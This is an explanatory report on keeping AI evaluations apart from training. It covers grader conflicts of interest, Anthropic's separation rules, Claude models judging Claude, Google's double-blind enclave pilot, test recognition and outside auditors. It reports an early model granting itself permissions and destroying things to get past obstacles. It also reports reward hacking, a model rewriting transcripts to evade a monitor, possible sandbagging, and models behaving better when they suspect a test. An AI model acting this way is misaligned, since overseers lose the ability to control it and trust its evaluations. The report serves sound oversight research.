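Finally, a wall inside an AI company has to cover people as well as models. The engineers who build the tutor may also tune the grader, and a manager responsible for both is like the executives above the wall. The rules from finance apply to them with little change. A company could forbid the tutoring team from approving changes to the grader, keep the grading team's bonuses independent of tutor sales, and log any exceptions.

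### Changing what the judge's owner gains

An AI judge receives no salary, so its pay can't be changed as that of Gujarat's auditors was, but the company that sells it does respond to money. If a tutoring company chooses and pays for the grader that measures its students' progress, the grader's seller has a reason to keep the scores high, as the benchmark vendors with training-data clients do. The seller can do this without leaking any information, by adjusting the grader until customers are happy. A grader trained on customers' approval may also have learned to be generous, and clearing its context wouldn't remove that bias from its weights.

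The Gujarat reforms suggest a different arrangement, in which an exam board could collect fees from all the tutoring companies, choose graders at random from an approved pool and pay for them itself. A tutoring company that didn't know which model would mark its students would find it harder to coach them to suit that model. This would help less if all the models in the pool overrated the same things, and the experiments on judges from different developers suggest that they often would.

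Repeated measurements would catch that, if people made them. Human experts could re-mark 100 randomly chosen essays by students who used the tutor and 100 randomly chosen essays by students who didn't. If the gap between the AI's mark and the expert's varied from essay to essay with a standard deviation of one point, the check would have about an 80% chance of detecting an AI bias of 0.4 points in favour of the tutored students. The grader's seller could earn more for accurate marks, as the auditors did in the second year of the trial.

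No bank, law firm or auditor in these studies used such a design with AI systems, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The Gujarat auditors knew the true readings, or could have taken them, and many chose to report false ones. Better incentives could correct that quickly. But an AI grader may give a wrong mark because of preferences it acquired in training, and its seller may not know how to remove them even when it would earn more from accurate grading.

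## How evaluation teams keep tests and training apart

The people who test a new AI model before release usually work for the same company as the people who train it. When the testers find a flaw, the trainers want to fix it, and the easiest fix is often to train on the test that exposed it. Some developers have written rules against this, but outsiders can check few of them.

Anthropic sets out its rules in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. The rules aim to prevent what the company calls Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A model trained directly on an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developer intended, may learn to behave well only on that test. Trying many changes and keeping those that improve the test result can have the same effect, as can training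 that supervises the chain of thought.

### Anthropic's rules for its own training

Anthropic filters published tests out of its training data with canary strings. A canary string is a unique run of characters that a test's makers put in each of its files, so that a developer can find and exclude any document that contains it. The method misses copies without the string, such as a forum post that quotes only the questions.

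Anthropic also says that it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment evaluations to train Mythos Preview. This looks stricter than its earlier practice, because it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like its blackmail tests. The company doesn't train directly against its alignment audits or against the monitors that watch its models during training and use.

It makes two exceptions to its rule against training on monitors that read the chain of thought or the network's internal activity. One is the error that showed chains of thought to reward code. The other is some fine-tuning data from earlier models' transcripts, which Anthropic had screened with filters that could read the chain of thought. Such a filter can act like a grader, because if it discards transcripts with suspicious reasoning, the new model learns only from reasoning that looks clean.

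| Rule or check | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Public alignment tests stay out of training | Anthropic's statement |
| Training includes no copies of alignment tests | Anthropic's statement |
| Reward code can't read the chain of thought | Failed in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes |
| A monitor looks for reward hacking during training | A key part caught about 90% of realistic examples |
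| Staff screen training tasks for faults before use | Found numerous faults and missed others; Anthropic hasn't measured how well it works |

Only one of the three separation rules at the top of the table has a published figure, and that rule failed. The other two may well have held, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's word. The company removed some details from this part of the public document to protect its intellectual property. Its technical staff can read the full version, and it plans to show that version to some outside reviewers.

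### What still flows from the tests to training

Anthropic acts on what its audits and monitors find, so they influence training indirectly. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, the company may add examples of the right behaviour. If a model exploits a faulty reward, the company repairs the reward. For subtler problems such as blackmail, the team looks for the cause and applies a fix only when it is confident it understands the problem.

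A team can fix a model's behavior without training on the test. In one recent case, a model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between datasets about the safety of AI agents, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It corrected the imbalance without training on any requests about safety research, so any improvement on those requests had to come from removing the cause.

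Anthropic organises this work in three layers, modelled on the usual division of data into training, validation and test sets. The outer layer is the audits and monitoring. When these reveal a problem, the team builds a small, fixed test that reproduces it and uses that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that differs from both.

The team's fixes will probably overfit to the small test, because the team uses it repeatedly. That does little harm if the final verdict comes from the outer layer, which the team uses to learn what went wrong but not to score each attempted fix. Over several generations of models, the outer layer could become less reliable too. If Anthropic audits each new model in much the same way, the fixes prompted by one audit will shape the model tested in the next.

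The company used this approach after staff working with an early version of Mythos Preview saw it give itself extra permissions or destroy things to get round obstacles. It added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. Some start after the model has apparently misbehaved, and train it to admit this and avoid making things worse. The tasks give no reward for finishing the job, since such a reward would encourage the model to hide its shortcuts. The team designed the tasks to differ from the evaluations and didn't use evaluation results to adjust them.

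Anthropic judges there is a low risk that Mythos Preview overfitted its alignment evaluations. But the evaluations didn't reveal the most worrying behaviour in the early pilot, which came to light during real work. Even when a barrier keeps a test free of contamination, the test can still miss problems its designers didn't think of.

### What a monitor's feedback gives away

A stress test of the training monitor gives some idea of what could happen if the rule against training on monitors failed. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to make detection less likely. In a single attempt, the model lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged every kind of hack often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe problem.

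In a second version, the model had up to ten rounds, with five variants in each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the hacks then fell below the threshold for a severe problem. This version allowed many more attempts as well as feedback, so it can't show how much the feedback alone contributed.

Anthropic considers the second version unrealistically difficult because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. That is reasonable as long as it remains true. But the monitor's reliability then depends partly on the barrier around it, so an error like the one that exposed the chains of thought could weaken both the barrier and the monitor.

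### Claude models as judges of Claude

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), other Claude models did much of the work in the model's alignment assessment. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts that Anthropic screened for unexpected behaviour. In about 2,600 automated sessions, the new model's auditors were Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with any request. Opus 4.7 also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles.

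Mythos Preview reviewed a near-final draft of the card, with access to internal discussions about it. It found the draft mostly accurate but recommended disclosing that no evaluation tested for training-gaming, where a model behaves well in training only to influence how training changes it.

The objection to this arrangement is that models with similar training may overlook the same things. If Opus 4.7 does not identify a certain kind of shortcut as odd, it may leave the shortcut out of a summary, and nobody relying on that summary can catch it. Agreement between the investigators and the scorer would not reveal the omission.

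A judge may also have helped to teach the model it assesses. A version of Opus 4.6 scored how well Mythos Preview followed Anthropic's principles. If Opus 4.6 also wrote any of the transcripts on which Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos Preview, it was both teacher and judge.

Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7's judgments may carry that model's biases, but considers the effect small. It again cites a test that changes only the label on the work. That test can't detect a blind spot the two models share.

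Anthropic still has practical reasons to use Claude judges. A less capable judge may not understand what a strong agent did. Anthropic would have to send confidential training transcripts to a competitor to use that competitor's best model. It can also adapt its own models for judging, for example by removing their tendency to refuse, while a competitor's service may not allow such changes. Using a judge from another developer also removes only a modest part of the errors that judges share, at least on the benchmarks where researchers have compared them.

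These are good reasons to let Claude models do most of the reading, but not all of it. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8 on a smaller set of scenarios. Human checks of Anthropic's own audits would help too, though a random sample may miss rare failures. Suppose 26 of the 2,600 sessions contain serious misbehaviour and the Claude judge misses half of them. If people reread 200 of the sessions that the judge passed, they would have only about a 65% chance of finding any of the 13 missed cases.

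A judge from another developer could read every session that Anthropic is willing to share, and people could then examine the sessions where the two judges disagree. This would use human time better than random sampling, but it would miss anything both judges overlook.

### Naming the grader

Outsiders can assess a judge's independence only if they know which model it is. STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to name the automated grader and validate it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post in a series by an international network of AI evaluators, calls more generally for enough information for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

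Readers can tell from the grader's name whether it belongs to the same family as the model under test, but not whether the two share training data. Teams usually validate the grader by comparing its marks with those of human experts. Its accuracy on answers from one source may not carry over to another, as Mao and colleagues found in mathematics. For a safety evaluation, the best sample of answers would come from the model being tested and include enough serious failures to show how often the grader misses them.

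### Promises not to log the questions

An outside evaluator first has to keep the test questions from the developer. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can download them and run the test on its own computers. Otherwise, it normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers.

Evaluators have long relied on contracts and zero-logging agreements, in which the developer promises not to store the questions. Google, whose outside testers include national AI safety institutes, has used such protections for years, according to Isaac and colleagues. An evaluator can't easily verify this promise, because it has no way to confirm that no log exists. Even an honest company might accidentally keep a copy, for example in an error log.

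*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Google's pilot of an alternative, supports the worry about contamination by citing Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. Because Xu and colleagues examined public benchmarks, their finding shows that developers often fail to keep known test material out of training, but not that zero-logging agreements fail.

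An evaluator could partly check whether a developer has kept an agreement by planting an invented fact in the test questions and asking the developer's later models about it. If a model reproduced the fact, that would be strong evidence of a leak, but failure to reproduce it would prove little, because models don't memorise everything they see once.

The evaluator could also ask for a copy of the weights, but few companies would agree, since the weights are among their most valuable assets. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

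### How the double-blind pilot worked

The pilot Google announced in August 2026 used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange. Two evaluators ran separate tests. AVERI, an institute that works on independent checks of AI systems, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

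Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure as follows.

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and any code for the test.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software, and compares it with the fingerprint of the software it has agreed to trust.
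4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practise with.
5. Each party uploads its confidential material and code. It may black out passages of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A program confirms that the blacked-out passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
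7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on.

Software companies have long wanted this kind of arrangement for other secrets. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They can inspect a short program that compares two numbers and deletes them, and then give it their bank balances. An AI evaluation is harder because the program itself contains secrets, so the procedure needs the approved list.

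OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the pilot divided information.

| Material | Google DeepMind | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Could see | Could not see |
| Test prompts | Could not see | Could see |
| Model's responses | Could not see | Could see |

The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff evaluate them. Using staff instead of the specially trained AI models that AILuminate normally uses also avoided the problem of a judge related to the model being tested.

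A 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset, so a failure of the protection would have exposed nothing confidential. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect a company's real model and an evaluator's real test at the same time. Its technical report gives no scores, so it is evidence about the barrier and not about Gemini's safety.

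### What the secure hardware proves

Each processor of this kind contains secret numbers from the factory, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. The signed fingerprint, called an attestation, therefore proves that a genuine chip is running a particular set of software, but not what that software does.

To check whether an enclave is running the published code, an evaluator needs the source code and a way to build exactly the same finished program from it. If the rebuilt program's fingerprint matches the enclave's, the enclave is running the published code. A single independent expert can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and getting a different fingerprint.

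Trask and colleagues disclose that the pilot fell short of this standard in several ways. Google couldn't replace all its proprietary components in time, so nobody outside the company could inspect all the code that ran the model or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. A fingerprint can show that the uninspected code didn't change during the test, but not that the code was unable to copy the prompts.

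Outsiders also can't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The last point matters more because Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer in the pilot. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to break it, but here the cloud company was also the party the evaluators wanted to keep the prompts from. Running the test on another company's cloud would give evaluators more protection, but Google would then have to trust that company's machines with its weights.

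Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) supports this caution. It reports on a security review of a Meta system that uses the same general approach to process private messages, and recommends including all critical data in the fingerprint ("measuring" it) and never trusting anything unmeasured.

An evaluator may also want to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A fingerprint of the software can't show this if the weights arrive separately. The evaluator could ask the enclave model and the public version the same harmless questions and compare their answers, though small differences in how the two run could make the comparison inexact.

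None of this suggests that Google saw the prompts. The pilot replaced part of a promise with a technical check, so less has to be taken on trust than under a zero-logging agreement. But the barrier keeps only the test questions secret. AILuminate's makers publish its hazard categories and supply practice prompts, so a developer can still train its model for this kind of test.

The method also has to scale from Flash Lite, which ran on a single graphics processor, to the largest models, which need many. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. The main bottleneck is the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

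### What the barriers cost

Keeping tests and training apart slows down fixes. Anthropic took several months to develop its fix for blackmail because it looked for a cause and avoided training data that resembled the test. It has deliberately left some other problems alone, including whistleblowing, in which a model reports suspected wrongdoing on its own initiative. Anthropic says it hasn't done the analysis needed for a principled fix. Training directly on examples might have reduced the behaviour quickly, but Anthropic would then have had less reason to trust its test for it.

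Debugging is also harder when neither side can see everything. If Gemini gives a strange answer inside an enclave, the evaluator can't examine the model and Google can't examine the prompt. Practising with mock versions will catch many faults, but not those that appear only with the real material. Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the test itself. OpenAI found errors in FrontierMath because it could see the problems, and a developer without that access could not have reported them.

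A second drawback affects elicitation, the attempt to find out the most a model can do. Evaluators often fine-tune a model on a type of task to make sure it isn't underperforming, accidentally or deliberately. Anthropic did not do this for the secret tasks in SHADE-Arena. The obvious method, training the model against a monitor that reads its chain of thought, could teach the model to hide things better.

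Anthropic instead searched for prompts that brought out the best performance, and tested a version of the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Neither raised the success rate significantly. The company still can't rule out deliberate underperformance, because the model can probably tell that the tasks are tests. Training a separate copy that would never be released could provide a rough upper limit, and the untrained model's result would provide a lower limit, but the gap between them might be too wide to be useful.

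The third drawback is lost feedback for safety training. A transcript in which a model gives dangerous advice could be a valuable training example, but a double-blind test keeps it from the developer. The evaluator can describe the failure in general terms, which gives the developer less to work with, or hand over some of the failed prompts and stop using them, which leaves fewer prompts for testing.

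This loss may be smaller than it appears. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on advice about ethical dilemmas improved its behaviour more broadly than training it on scenarios like the tests. If that holds for other problems, a general description of a failure may be nearly as useful to a developer as the exact prompt. A likely exception is a fault that occurs only with a particular kind of prompt.

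### Models that recognise a test

Even when a barrier keeps every question secret, a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested because test scenarios often look artificial. For example, a fictional company's email may be suspiciously tidy, or the model may come across a secret and a chance to misuse it within minutes. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

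The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. Its researchers report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

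A model can consider that it might be in a test without being convinced of it, and how often models raise the possibility depends heavily on the material. In the institute's earlier testing, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a possible evaluation without being asked in 26.3% of cases in a test of sabotage, but in only 1.2% in a related test where it continued earlier work. When asked directly, it could distinguish evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

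The size of the distortion depends on how recognition changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate p when it doesn't suspect a test and never does when it suspects one. If it suspects a test in a share a of the sessions, the evaluation will measure

p(1 − a).

With a true rate of 1% and a suspicion rate of 43%, the measured rate would be 0.57%. With a suspicion rate of 96%, it would be 0.04%, so 2,600 sessions would show about one case instead of 26. This example is pessimistic because a suspicious model may behave no differently. A model that is equally suspicious in real use may also behave equally well there.

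In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity, and an AI judge decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the audits' results.

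Anthropic tried to measure how recognising a test affects Opus 4.8's behaviour by suppressing the internal signals linked to that recognition. The model became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse, and more prone to deception and important omissions. But its remarks about being tested fell about as much when Anthropic suppressed one of the meaningless signals used for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether the method removed the model's awareness of being tested or just disturbed the network.

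Training can teach a model to look for tests even if developers keep the evaluation questions out of the training data, because a grader scores nearly everything the model does during training. In roughly one in a thousand reinforcement learning episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to please a grader even when this conflicted with the purpose of the task, and sometimes about whether the task was a trap. A preliminary examination of its internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes.

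More realistic tests should help. Opus 4.8 judged audit transcripts based on real sessions to be more realistic than fully simulated ones, though less realistic than genuine use. Monitoring a model during real work avoids artificial scenarios, and real work exposed the early Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. But the model may do harm before anyone notices the fault.

### Outside auditors

Most of these rules depend on a developer's own account of its training. That may change in the United States, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

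The accord originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

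These deadlines call for independence on the board committee but set no standard of independence for the auditors. Each company hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. An auditor could also sell training data to the company it audits, or use the company's own model to read the transcripts. ISO/IEC 17024 at least requires organisations that both train and certify people to document the threat to their impartiality. A comparable rule for AI auditors could require them to disclose who pays them, what else they sell to the developer, and which models they use as judges.

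Auditors' access will matter as much as their independence. To check whether a developer kept its tests out of training, they would need to search the training data and inspect samples of what the reward code received. An auditor who sees only the finished model and the developer's written policies could confirm that the rules exist, but not that the developer followed them.
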